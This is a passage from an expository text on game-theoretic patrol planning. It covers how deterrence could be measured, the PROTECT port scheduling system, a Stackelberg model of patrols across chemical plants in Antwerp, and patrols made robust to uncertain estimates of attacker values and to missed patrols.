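All of these studies measure what the defender found or how the defender moved. A planner mainly wants to know how many attacks the patrols deterred, and finds can rise whether attacks increase or decrease. Suppose a patrol catches 30 poachers a month out of 100 attempts, and after a new schedule it catches 36. From the arrests alone, rangers can't tell whether there were 120 attempts with the same 30% chance of capture or 60 attempts with a 60% chance.

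Telling these cases apart requires a count of attacks that does not depend on the patrols. In a park, a separate team could search randomly chosen plots at regular intervals. On a railway, inspectors could check a random sample of passengers each month. The 16% share of evaders in the Los Angeles trial does not come from a random sample, because the schedules determined whom the officers checked.

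The researchers could then assign the new schedule to some areas or months at random and compare the counts. Areas would need to be far enough apart that poachers who leave one do not move to the next, because that move would look like a success in the comparison. Delle Fave and colleagues would like to run an experiment of about a year to see how riders adapt, but report that security agencies avoid long trials because they interfere with everyday work. Even a long trial would not help with terrorism, since attacks on any one port are too rare for a comparison of counts.

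### Patrols that people can carry out

PROTECT's designers first let boats travel between almost any two targets in the port. This approach required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and ignored that a crew can watch several neighbouring targets at once. The crews also felt micromanaged. Grouping the targets into areas solved all three problems and let the crews decide how to move within an area, but it made the plans less precise.

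The officers who used the schedules also had to believe that they were random. One user complained that a patrol area kept coming up, and An and colleagues explained that its value was about ten times that of the areas that boats rarely visited. Another noticed that in a test of 60 days no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If the program draws one of 24 hours each day, any given hour has a 7.8% chance of never appearing in 60 days, so on average nearly two hours will be missing. The gaps were consistent with a random schedule, but the team had to write a plain explanation of probability to show this. Users who fill such gaps by hand make the patrol more predictable.

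Staff must also be able to change the plan. PROTECT's users can review a schedule, add constraints and run the program again. Each constraint may increase the expected loss, as Laan's required visits did, and the program can show the increase before the officer accepts the constraint.

### Planning with wrong estimates

Chemical plants often stand close together, and one patrol may guard several companies' sites. Zhang, Reniers and colleagues (2019), in *CCP game*, model a team that drives between five plants in the port of Antwerp. A patrol lasts 30 minutes, inspecting a plant takes five to nine minutes, and an attack takes ten minutes. Each minute that the team and the attacker spend in the same plant gives the team a 5% chance of detecting the attacker. The plant's own guards and cameras may also detect the attacker.

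| Patrol | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| None | −8.35 |
| Random moves with equal odds | −8.24 |
| Best fixed route | −7.70 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | −6.24 |

The payoff without a patrol is calculated from the same inputs. Random driving is barely better than not patrolling, because the team rarely reaches plant A, the most attractive target and the farthest from the base. The best fixed route guards A well, so the attacker attacks C. The equilibrium patrol spreads its time so that the attacker's best choice is plant E, which has the strongest security of its own. These figures come from assumed inputs, and nobody has tested the patrols in the port.

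In the model, a new team needs 11 minutes to reach plant A at the start of its shift. The previous team keeps patrolling A until the new team arrives, so that an attacker gains nothing by striking at the change of shift. The planner shortens the patrol time slightly to make up for the extra minutes.

Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the defender knows only a range for each of the attacker's gains. For any patrol, the defender uses the low end of every range to find the highest payoff the attacker can be sure of. The attacker might choose any target whose payoff could exceed this, and the defender assumes the attacker will pick the one that hurts the defender most. The robust patrol is the one that loses least under this assumption.

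In the earlier reserve example, the attacker valued A at 5 and the defender lost 10 there. Suppose the planner knows only that the attacker's value for A is between 4 and 6.

| Nights with a patrol at A | Loss if the attacker values A at 5 | Loss if the attacker values A at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 46%, best for a value of 5 | 2.76 | 5.40 |
| 51%, robust | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 62.5%, minimax | 3.75 | 3.75 |

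A patrol tuned to a value of 5 loses almost twice as much if the true value is 6, because the attacker switches from B to A. The robust patrol prevents this switch when the estimate is wrong, but loses 0.30 more when the estimate is right. The minimax patrol ignores the attacker's values and loses more in both cases as a result.

Crews also miss patrols. If one patrol in ten never leaves the base, the effect in the three-target example is the same as with the 90% detection rate considered earlier. The defender then loses 4.13 with the best patrol, or 4.38 if the planner ignores the missed patrols and keeps the original odds. An and colleagues simulated errors of this kind by shifting coverage probabilities by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. With these errors, the quantal response patrol did better than the patrol for a perfectly rational attacker at every sensitivity they tried. They explain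 that the patrol for a perfectly rational attacker leaves several targets tied for the defender's worst outcome, so an error at any of them raises the loss, while the quantal response patrol typically has only one such target.
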